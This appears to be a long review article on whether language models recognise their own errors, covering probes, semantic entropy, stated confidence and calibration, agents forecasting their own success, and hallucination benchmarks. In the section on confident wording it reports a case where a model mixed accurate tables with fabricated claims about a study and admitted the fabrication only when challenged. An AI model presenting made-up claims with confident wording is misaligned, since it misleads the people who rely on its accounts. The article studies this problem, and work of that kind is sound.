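Recognising a name is different from registering that a particular answer is wrong. To test whether a model registers its errors, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. Ferrando and colleagues used a single feature to make this prediction on questions that a small Gemma chat model had answered rather than declined, and reached an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature was also active on news text about undisclosed facts, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

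In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, detected errors on mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.955, though on a sample of only 100. In one problem, the model used 30 instead of 7 for the number of days in a week and answered 7,800 instead of 1,820. It rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe put the probability of error at 0.932. The paper concludes that "the model knows it is wrong but does not say so".

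There are at least two reasons for doubt. First, the result did not carry over well to another kind of question. Probes trained on commonsense questions reached only 0.63 to 0.69 on them, and probes trained on mathematics did worse. Second, a probe may detect something much simpler than awareness of an error. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) points out that the length of the working, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem help to predict whether the answer is right. Hard problems produce long workings and more mistakes, so a probe that had learned only to recognise long workings would beat chance. The paper therefore compares its probes with a classifier that uses only features of the text, such as how often the model backtracks and where the final answer appears. Without such a comparison, a high AUROC is weak evidence that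 the model registers its errors.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan et al., 2025) offers the most direct evidence against the claim that a model registers its own errors. It divides false answers by their cause. A model that knows nothing about Brenda Johnston may still complete "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of" with "Portland". This is called an unassociated hallucination, because the name contributes little to the answer. Completing the same sentence about Barack Obama with "Chicago" is an associated hallucination, because Obama's name and Chicago often occur together. The same association gives the right answer when the question is where he studied.

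To tell the two apart, Cheang and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they labelled the error associated. They then tested how well several signals in Llama 3 8B separated each kind of error from correct answers:

| Signal | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
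|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe on attention to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probe on the name itself | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 |

The signals that work well on unassociated errors are poor or useless on associated ones. Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly shows whether the model is drawing on stored associations, which it does for both true answers and associated errors. This fits the Karpathy example, where a familiar name made the model behave as though it had a fact to recall. The limitation matters in practice because people tend to ask about well-known subjects, where associated errors are more common. They made up 14% of answers about the subjects with the most Wikipedia views, but only 1% for those with the fewest.

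The study covers two small open models completing short factual sentences, so it doesn't settle what a probe could find in a large model that reasons at length. But it shows that the claim "models know when they are wrong" is too broad. A model's internal state often differs when it answers about a name that was rare in its training data, and perhaps when it makes an arithmetic error, but a confident error based on a familiar association can look like ordinary recall. The Portland agent's assumption is probably such an error, since "Portland" often appears with "Oregon" in text.

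Even a good probe would be of limited use to most people who run agents, because it needs access to the model's internal activity, which companies that sell models through an online interface generally do not provide.

### Disagreement between repeated answers

Anyone who can send a question several times can look for another signal. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates when Kalai and colleagues asked for Kalai's birthday three times, and this disagreement alone suggests that the model was guessing. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues described in their 2024 paper, turns such disagreement into a number. It works as follows:

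1. Ask the model the same question several times, say ten, with some randomness in its choice of tokens.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same cluster if each implies the other, which a second language model can check.
3. Work out the share pₖ of the answers that fall in each cluster k. (A variant weights the answers by the probabilities the model assigned to them.)
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

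Suppose that of ten answers to the question about Michael Batkin, five are tennis, three are pickleball and two are chess. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. If nine answers are tennis and one is pickleball, it is about 0.33. If all ten are tennis, it is zero. A detector flags an answer when the entropy is above a chosen threshold. Grouping by meaning matters because counting distinct texts would treat "Tennis", "He plays tennis" and "Batkin is a tennis player" as three different answers.

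Entropy does not reveal an error that the model repeats every time. If the association between Obama and Chicago is strong enough, the model answers that he was born in Chicago all ten times, and the entropy is zero, just as it would be for ten answers of "Honolulu". Cheang and colleagues report that methods based on consistency are poor at distinguishing such associated errors from correct answers. Kim and colleagues found a similar weakness. When the model was allowed to answer "I don't know", detectors based on uncertainty missed about half of the errors that persisted through every rewording.

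Low entropy therefore means the model is consistent, which is evidence of truth only if its consistent answers are usually true. High entropy is more informative, although it can also mean the question has several right answers.

The method is harder to apply to agents. Asking a question ten times takes ten times as much compute, and a single agent run may take many minutes. Some actions, such as buying a ticket, can't be repeated just to see whether the result changes. Sampling only the plan would take less compute, but ten plans for the Portland trip might all go to Oregon even if the user meant a different Portland.

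### Stated confidence against actual accuracy

The simplest approach is to ask the model how sure it is. The answer is text like any other, so it need not reflect anything inside the model, but researchers can compare it with the results. The most common summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

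ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |conf_b − acc_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, n is the total, and conf_b and acc_b are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), six models acting as agents searched a folder of invented financial documents to answer 41 questions. Each model answered every question three times and stated a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. The table shows results for two of the models when the folder also contained irrelevant documents.

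| Stated confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: answers | GPT-5.6 Sol: average confidence | GPT-5.6 Sol: correct | Fable 5: answers | Fable 5: average confidence | Fable 5: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60 | 0 | – | – | 6 | 42.5% | 16.7% |
| 60–79 | 2 | 75.0% | 0% | 5 | 72.0% | 100% |
| 80–89 | 3 | 86.0% | 33.3% | 26 | 85.4% | 65.4% |
| 90–100 | 118 | 98.4% | 81.4% | 81 | 93.5% | 88.9% |

With these four bins, the ECE is about 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.10 for Anthropic's Fable 5. This difference understates how much more useful Fable 5's confidence scores are for finding errors. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 22 of its 26 wrong answers with a confidence of 90 or more, compared with 9 of 23 for Fable 5. A user who checked only the answers below 90 would therefore have caught 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's errors and 14 of Fable 5's.

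The experiment is small, and its only author works at a company. Its automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong, such as dates in a different format, which makes the models look more overconfident than they were. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80, but this fell to about 50% under a provisional regrading. Sánchez claims only that confident wrong answers remain common under every scoring method he tried.

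Some models look better on a test of plain questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models and graded them with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and a model does best on average by reporting its true belief. Picking one of four options at random and stating 25% confidence gives 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the 0.105 of a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models, came last with 0.367.

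The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a low score does not prove that a model judges itself well. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question, including "unknowable" ones, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually stated 25% confidence, although they picked the right option far more than a quarter of the time. Overconfidence is therefore not universal, and some models can lower their stated confidence when a question is obviously unanswerable.

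Calibration also varies with the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) rates none of its models as well calibrated, with the best ECE values at 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. At the highest confidence level, though, GPT-5.2 had an error of only 0.008. A later model from the same company was right on 81% of the document questions for which it reported near certainty. The models and the tasks both differ, so the comparison doesn't show that calibration declined, but a user can't assume that good calibration on proofs will hold for document search.

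The wording of the request also affects calibration. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) asked models to judge whether summaries were faithful to their sources. Its prompts, which include a guide to what each confidence level means, improved calibration for every model. The paper also finds that newer commercial models' judgements fit their stated confidence better than older models' do. The improvement from prompting was shown on one task, with prompts that ordinary users don't write.

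### Reward training and longer reasoning

OpenAI found that GPT-4's calibration got worse after reinforcement learning, and more recent work describes the same problem in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) argues that the usual right-or-wrong reward encourages overconfident guessing, and reports that training with it substantially worsens calibration on kinds of task not included in the training. This happens because a wrong answer earns zero whether the model states 99% or 10% confidence, so the reward never corrects the stated confidence.

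Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, likewise find that models trained this way become too confident in their wrong answers. They also argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration push the model's weights in conflicting directions. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) agrees that calibration has to be trained for, but reports that accuracy and calibration improved together in mathematics and code. These results are compatible because Ma and colleagues also improved calibration without losing accuracy once they separated the two objectives.

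The evidence on longer reasoning is mixed. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models become better calibrated as they work through a problem, and that their advantage over other models grows with size. But forcing them to keep reasoning did not necessarily help further. In ConfidenceBench, where lower scores are better, GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, then worsened slightly to 0.121 at high effort.

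*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) reports the opposite. As Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its overconfidence rose from 6% to 21.3% on statements from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, and from 15.6% to 35.6% on a set of cancer-risk assessments. The model had to guess how confident the experts had been in each statement, so the result shows that it overestimated the experts' certainty, which is related to overconfidence in its own answers but not the same.

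*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a pattern that could explain some of the disagreement. With a little reasoning, the model catches slips and its calibration improves. With a moderate amount, it has settled on an approach and elaborates on it, and its calibration is at its worst. With a lot, it sometimes abandons a bad approach, so its calibration improves again, though the model remains overconfident. If this is right, the effect of extra reasoning depends on how much reasoning the model was already doing and whether its first idea was sound. A user who turns up the reasoning setting can't tell which of these cases applies.

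### Confident wording and the people who read it

Most people never see a confidence score, so they can judge how confident a model is only from its wording. Kim and colleagues argue that confident wrong answers are more dangerous than hesitant ones because nothing prompts the reader to check them. This is plausible, but their experiments measured models and detectors, so they do not show how readers behave.

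Sánchez describes using Fable 5 to help prepare his paper in September 2026. The model produced accurate tables from his results, but in the same responses it made three unsupported claims about how the study worked, including that the paper had no test of multi-step questions. He saw no obvious difference in tone between the tables and the false claims. He noticed the problem because the model's account of the study was inconsistent, and he then checked the documents. The model replied that the tables were real and that it had fabricated the claims.

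The admission came after Sánchez had challenged the claims and checked the sources, so it shows only that the model could agree with a correction, not that it had known all along. The reader in this case had also designed the study himself. A colleague who received the same response would have been much less likely to notice the inconsistency, and the accurate tables would have given them a reason to trust it. A single case can't show how often readers are misled.

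A numerical score would not necessarily solve this. If GPT-5.6 Sol gives nearly every answer the same 98% confidence, a reader who learns that only about 81% are right on a certain kind of question can discount them all, but still doesn't know which to check.

### From one answer to a whole run

An agent may be right to be confident at each step and still be likely to fail. If a run succeeds only when every step is right, its chance of success is

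P(success) = P(s₁) · P(s₂ | s₁) · … · P(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

where sᵢ means that step i is right. Each factor after the first assumes that the earlier steps were right. Suppose the Portland agent has a 70% chance of having chosen the right city. After that, it has a 98% chance at each of four steps: finding the dates, choosing the flights, choosing the hotel and paying. Its chance of booking the right trip is 0.7 × 0.98⁴, or about 65%. Yet if someone asks how sure it is of the hotel, 98% is a fair answer to that question, because the city is now simply part of the task. Nothing in the later steps lowers its confidence.

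This product simplifies real runs, since an agent can correct some of its mistakes and others don't affect the result. An agent needs an estimate for the whole run, which it can't get from its confidence in the last step.

Sánchez's data suggest that models do not lower their confidence enough when an answer depends on more steps. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered all the questions designed to need two linked look-ups, 92.6% of those designed to need three, 76.5% for four and 66.7% for five. Yet it gave a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers. The exact figures are uncertain because the number of look-ups is the designer's label and only seven questions had five.

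### Agents forecast their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark that requires substantial changes to real software, on average 107 lines across about four files. A separate agent built on the same model then estimated the probability of success for the whole run, so the study measures how well a model predicts another copy of itself.

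The estimating agent could read the code but not change it or run tests. In one condition it saw only the task and the existing code, before any work began. In another it saw the run after 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. In a third it reviewed the finished change. The table gives the average estimates and the share of tasks that succeeded.

| Model | After 25% of steps | After 50% | After 75% | Finished change | Actual success |
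|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

Gemini 3 Pro's estimates averaged 99% before the work began. For all three models, the estimates fell during the run and rose again when the agent saw a finished change. Confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, and the average estimates for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other, so the fall is weak evidence that the models were registering their errors. Claude Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic by the 75% mark, but it was still close to chance at telling which runs would fail.

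Seeing the finished work didn't help much either. Reviews of the finished change had an AUROC of 0.58 for GPT-5.2 Codex, 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. Estimates made before work began were slightly better, at 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53, although with 100 tasks the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. In one case, an agent put the chance of success at 45% because the change required the exact name of a browser setting that it had no way to look up. The reviewing agent saw a tidy patch and put the chance at 82%, but the patch failed.

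Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence. One patch, which also failed, added a field to a list of data to fetch. The ordinary review gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting review found that a later function would leave the field out of the output, and gave it 25%. Across all tasks, the new instruction lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, but each review cost more than twice as much.

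However, a model can lower its confidence without getting better at telling good patches from bad. The instruction to look for bugs lowered GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence by 11 to 12 points on both successful and failed tasks. Rescaling the original estimates reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.01, much lower than the bug hunt did, but made it no easier to distinguish good patches from bad. The other two models' confidence fell more on failed tasks, which would be an improvement in judgement, but the difference was not statistically significant.

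A second opinion from another company's model may help less than expected. When the three models predicted, before the work began, whether an attempt would succeed, they agreed on 87% of the tasks but were right on only 13% of those. When instructed to look for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right on 38% of those.

The experiment has limits. A coding agent in ordinary use can usually run tests, and a failed test is better evidence of an error than the agent's low confidence. The three models are also no longer the newest. More capable successors will probably succeed on more of these tasks, which would narrow the gap between forecast and result even if their forecasts stayed the same. A repeat of the experiment would have to find a higher AUROC to show that self-assessment had improved.

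## Benchmarks of factual, logical, temporal and multimodal error

Agents are poor at predicting their own success, so researchers have to use external tests to measure how often a model hallucinates. They usually use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Its designers have to decide what counts as true, whether to count answers, claims or steps, and how to score "I don't know". These choices are not standardized, so two teams can report very different hallucination rates for the same model without either making a mistake.

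### Recall of facts: AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall for Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. Each question has one short, exact answer, and the models answer without documents or tools.

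An automated agent running GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications. It then revised or dropped any that were ambiguous or made no sense without the source text. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the agent changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon mine at a copper price of 70 cents per pound.

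A grading model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares each answer with the reference and gives it one of four grades. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, the reference answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. "24.8" is correct, "25" partially correct and "28.0" incorrect. If the tested model replies that it isn't certain of the value, the grade is "not attempted".

A guess that comes with an admission of ignorance also counts as not attempted. In an example from the grader's instructions, a model responds that it does not know who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in epistemology, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is the correct answer, but the response gets neither credit nor a penalty.

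The instructions are less consistent about precision. If the reference is "100 million", an answer of "100.2 million" is correct, but if the reference is 28, "28.1 million" is only partially correct. An answer of "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is version 1.5.0 of a software library, because version numbers must match exactly. The model loses a point for an incorrect answer but not for a partially correct one.

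### Three scores from one set of answers

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Artificial Analysis calculates three scores from them:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so it runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly.

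Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 75% |
| Model B | 40 | 6 | 54 | 34 | 10% |

Model A answers more questions correctly, but model B makes a fifth as many errors. B's net score is slightly higher, but only because each error deducts a full point. Jackson and colleagues mention that a future version might deduct half a point, in which case A would score 45 and B 37. A leads whenever the penalty is below five-sixths of a point.

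In Kalai and colleagues' proposed scheme, a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. That threshold may suit someone who can check the answer afterwards, but probably not someone whose agent is about to buy a non-refundable ticket. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but it omits the penalty, so it doesn't specify how confident a model should be before answering.

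The denominator matters even more. Model A is wrong on 30% of all questions, 33% of the questions it attempts and 75% of the questions it does not answer correctly. Any of these could count as its hallucination rate. By the third measure, a model with 90 right answers, 8 wrong ones and 2 abstentions would have a rate of 80%, although it makes only two more errors than model B.

The DeepLearning.AI article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly defines the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which is impossible under that definition because the two would add up to more than 100%. The model gave incorrect answers to 88% of the 46% of questions it did not get right, or about 40% of all questions.

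On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, a model that refuses every question has a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. When the benchmark began, that net score would have ranked fourth among 36 models, though none of them refused more than 58% of questions. A weak model can also have a low hallucination rate. Around mid-September 2026, the benchmark listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the best net score and Claude Fable 5.1 the best accuracy.

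### The revision of October 2026

On 27 October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 1.1 of the benchmark. The company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had published, added new ones, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the new set has 3,000 private questions, which each model answers once. Keeping the questions private makes it harder for developers to train on them. The company also published a separate sample, and across 86 models the public and private scores differed by 0.2 points on average.

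At the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate and Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score. The table also includes Claude Opus 5.5, which led on net score until Carbon's results came out on 28 October. The numbers of wrong answers, Opus 5.5's accuracy and Fable 5.1's hallucination rate are approximate because they were calculated from the published scores.

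| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | about 4.5 | 11% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | about 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | about 22 | about 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | about 2 | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, although Fable 5.1 gives about eleven times as many wrong answers. With a penalty of three points per error, the same answers would give Argon about 42 and Fable 5.1 about 2. With a penalty of half a point, Fable 5.1 would lead by about ten.

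Artificial Analysis's net score favors Opus 5.5, but the weights in its overall Intelligence Index favor Argon on these results. Instead of the net score, the index uses a 10% weight for accuracy and a 5% weight for 100% minus the hallucination rate, which gives Argon about 9.6 points and Opus 5.5 about 9.0.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 11% for Carbon and 4% for Argon. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) nevertheless called Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Carbon ranked first on the net score, which also rewards correct answers.

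The scores have improved a great deal in a year. At the launch in 2025, only three models had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* soon reported a new high of 13. Carbon scored 54 on a revised set of questions, but the revision lowered scores by 2 points on average, so it doesn't explain the rise.

Most of the gain within Google's models came from fewer wrong answers. Between Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Carbon, accuracy rose from 54% to 58%, while wrong answers fell from about 40 per 100 questions to fewer than 5. This is good evidence that a developer can greatly reduce confident errors of this kind without a comparable gain in knowledge. It doesn't show how Google did it, or whether the model still holds back from answering when a request doesn't offer that option.

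The benchmark's original questions were all in English, many of its sources came from English-speaking countries, and GPT-5's role in writing the questions may have favored related models. It also doesn't measure accuracy in long answers or in answers based on documents given to the model. Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters for agents, because a model that doesn't recognize a term or an acronym will search for it badly. That seems right, but a test of recall would not have caught the Portland agent's promise of free cancellation.

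### Logic: false steps behind right and wrong answers

A model can reach a right answer through a false step, which a test that grades only the answer won't detect. Benchmarks of logical error therefore examine the reasoning steps.

A common benchmark task is to find the first mistake in a solution. In ProcessBench, a model is given a mathematics problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reproduces the prompt, under which the model has to give the number of the earliest paragraph that contains an error, or −1 if there is none. *LSR-Ben* (2026) sets a similar task for scientific problems and several kinds of logical reasoning, including deduction, induction and analogy. Answers are checked against a label that marks where each solution first goes wrong. Because the task stops at the first error, the designers don't have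 to settle the hard question of whether a later step is also wrong if it follows logically from a false premise.

These benchmarks measure how well a model finds errors in a solution it is given, not how often it makes such errors itself, so their scores can't be converted into hallucination rates. The response format also doesn't allow abstention. A model that can't determine whether the solution contains an error must still either mark a step as wrong or answer −1, which means that the solution is sound.

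Other rules count errors differently. Suppose a hall has 7 rows of 8 seats, 15 people are sitting in it, and a model works out how many seats are free:

1. There are 7 × 8 = 54 seats.
2. 54 − 15 = 39 seats are free.
3. Wait, 7 × 8 is 56.
4. So 56 − 15 = 41 seats are free.

These four lines contain zero, one or two errors, depending on the rule used to count them. The final answer is right, so a test that checks only answers finds no error. Under ProcessBench's instructions, the error is in step 1. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound, would count steps 1 and 2 as incorrect, because step 2 uses the false total to support a conclusion. It would accept a step that only restated the total. *InT* (2026), a paper on training models to repair their reasoning, counts an error as critical only if no later step corrects it, so it would find no critical errors here.

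*InT*'s rule makes sense if the aim is to explain wrong answers, because most false steps have no effect on the result. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traced which earlier steps each step in a reasoning model's working relied on. Of the false steps, 14.4% led to a wrong final answer, 6.0% fed into a correct one, and 79.6% had no connection to the final answer. A count of false steps would therefore make a model look much less reliable than its answers are. This is less reassuring for an agent, which may act on a false step, for example by sending an email or deleting a file, before it corrects itself.

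Benchmarks also differ in what they count as a logical error. Cossio's taxonomy gives an incorrect calculation within a worked solution as an example of a logical inconsistency. *LSR-Ben* has a separate category for computational errors, and *InT* gives "2+3=6" as an example of a factual error. *LSR-Ben* classifies a step as a factual error if it places John in London when the problem states that he lives in New York, although many researchers would call this a faithfulness error. Cossio reports that logical inconsistencies make up 19% of identified hallucinations and temporal errors 12%. Such shares depend heavily on how the person sorting the errors defines each category.

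Some reasoning benchmarks include faults other than false statements. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) describes PRMBench as covering redundant steps, logically invalid steps, and a third group that includes missing conditions and deceptive problems. A proof could therefore do badly on redundancy even if every statement in it is true. PRMBench has separate measures for accuracy on individual steps and for finding the first error.

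### Time: answers that change and keys that age

Much current testing leaves out facts that change, which is the simplest way for a benchmark to deal with them.

Google's FACTS suite doesn't cover fast-changing information, as Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *The FACTS Leaderboard*. Two of its four tests ask models short factual questions. The test without web search includes only questions whose answers don't change or that specify a date, such as who was US president in 1995. For the test with web search, three people judged whether each answer was likely to change within five years, and a question was kept only if all three thought it would not. These rules keep the reference answers valid for longer, but a model could score highly and still name last year's minister as the current one.

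AA-Omniscience gives priority to recent sources and requires version numbers where they matter, but it tests little recent knowledge. Fewer than 2% of the original questions were first answerable in 2025, the year it appeared.

If designers do include changing facts, the reference answers go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) examined five widely used factuality benchmarks and found that a considerable portion of their items were outdated. If a company has changed directors since a benchmark's answer key was written in 2022, a model that names the current director is marked wrong, while a model that names the former one is marked right. If 10 of 100 items were outdated in this way, a model with fully current knowledge could score at most 90, while one that had learned nothing since 2022 could score 100. The study tested mainly models from a few open-source families and no large or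 reasoning models, so it doesn't show how much outdated answers lower the scores of the leading commercial models.

A better answer key would record when each fact was true. Temporal databases do this, and *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) uses them to test models. If a database shows that one person chaired a harbour board from 2016 to 2021 and another has chaired it since, a program can generate questions about who chaired it in 2019 and who chairs it now. When a new chair takes over, updating the database changes only the second answer.

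Such a key can show that an answer is outdated, but not why the model gave it. The new fact may be missing from the model's training data, or the model may have learned both the old and new facts and produced the old one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) studies the second problem, which it calls "parametric temporal conflict", in open-weight models. Training on more recent text can supply a missing fact, but may not prevent the error when the model has already learned both.

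Mistakes about the order of events are hard to separate from other errors. One FACTS question asks which film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* came out first. The answer is *Grave of the Vampire*. To find it, a model has to identify the writer, find his films, date each one and compare the dates. A wrong answer could come from a missing film, a wrong date or a failure to put two correct dates in order, and the grader marks all three as incorrect. The benchmark therefore tests temporal reasoning, but its score doesn't measure the rate of temporal error.

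### Images and sound: things that are not there

*A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors about images into levels. At the object level, a model describes apples as peaches or miscounts them. At the attribute level, it recognises a clock but gets its shape, material or colour wrong. At the scene level, it identifies the objects but says one is to the right of another when it is to the left. All of these are faithfulness errors, and most research on them has focused on the object level.

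Chen and colleagues class other mistakes about images as factuality errors. A model may mistake the glass pyramid at the Louvre for one of the Egyptian pyramids, or describe the lungs in a COVID-19 patient's X-ray as healthy. In the second example the model has misread the image, but a checker would need medical knowledge to tell.

The FACTS test for images has about 1,500 questions. For each one, people wrote a list of facts and marked those that a satisfactory answer must include. A judge model then checks whether the whole response includes these essential facts (coverage) and whether it avoids conflicting with the list, the image or common knowledge (no contradiction). A response counts as accurate only if it passes both checks.

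This scoring is strict on long answers. One question asked for a detailed description of a mural that shows the first nine letters of the alphabet, with the H and the I in yellow. The response included all four essential facts but placed the artist's signature in white text inside the mural, whereas the list of facts had the name in black text below it. The response therefore failed, the same result it would have received for describing a different mural.

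On this test, Gemini 3 Pro avoided contradictions in 57.3% of its responses and covered the essential facts in 68.4%, but did both in only 46.1%, which is its accuracy score. About 11% of its responses therefore contradicted nothing but failed because they left something out. These omissions are not false statements, so 100 minus accuracy overstates the hallucination rate. GPT-5-mini avoided contradictions most often, in 65.1% of its responses, but ranked fifth on accuracy, with about 24% of its responses failing only because of omissions.

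The image test also includes unclear questions. In one, a model was asked what a locomotive was and in what year "it" was introduced. The model gave 1939 for the type and 1945 for that particular engine. The reference answer was 1949, and the judge reported a clear contradiction. The model may have been wrong, but "introduced" could refer to when the type first appeared or to when this engine entered service with a Mexican railway, and the response did separate the type from the individual engine. The grading cannot credit a reasonable reading that the question's author did not intend.

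The judge makes mistakes even on clearer questions. People who checked its decisions agreed with about 63% of the contradictions it reported, and it found 78% of the contradictions that people had found. A difference of a point or two between models therefore means little.

FACTS does not cover video, where a model can also invent an event or reverse the order of two events. *AudioProcessBench* includes false claims about whether a sound is audible. In its example, a model wrongly reports a dog's bark and later uses the bark to choose an answer. The benchmark labels both steps as existence errors. It does not count the second as a reasoning error, because the logic would be valid if the dog had barked.

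A model that generates images from text also makes a faithfulness error when the image contradicts the prompt, for example by showing a triangular clock when the user asked for an oval one. According to Chen and colleagues, the general image-quality metrics that researchers use for medical images miss such discrepancies in the details.

### Google's attempt at a single factuality score

FACTS consists of four tests. Besides the questions about images, it has 2,104 questions that models answer from memory (Parametric), 1,884 that they all answer with the same web search tool (Search), and long-form tasks based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens (Grounding). Cheng and colleagues recommend looking at the four results separately for the most complete picture, but the main leaderboard ranks models by the FACTS Score, the average of the four accuracies. The table gives some results from December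 2025. Newer models have since replaced most of those listed.

| Model | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search | FACTS Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 68.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 61.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 58.3 | 41.5 | 16.0 | 67.9 | 45.9 |

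Because the FACTS Score is an average, a model can't reach the top by being good at summaries alone. But the average can hide differences between models. Gemini 3 Pro has the highest score, yet it was worse than its predecessor at keeping to a document. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 have almost the same score but very different strengths. GPT-5 is nearly 14 points better on the web search test, so it would be the better choice for an agent that searches the web.

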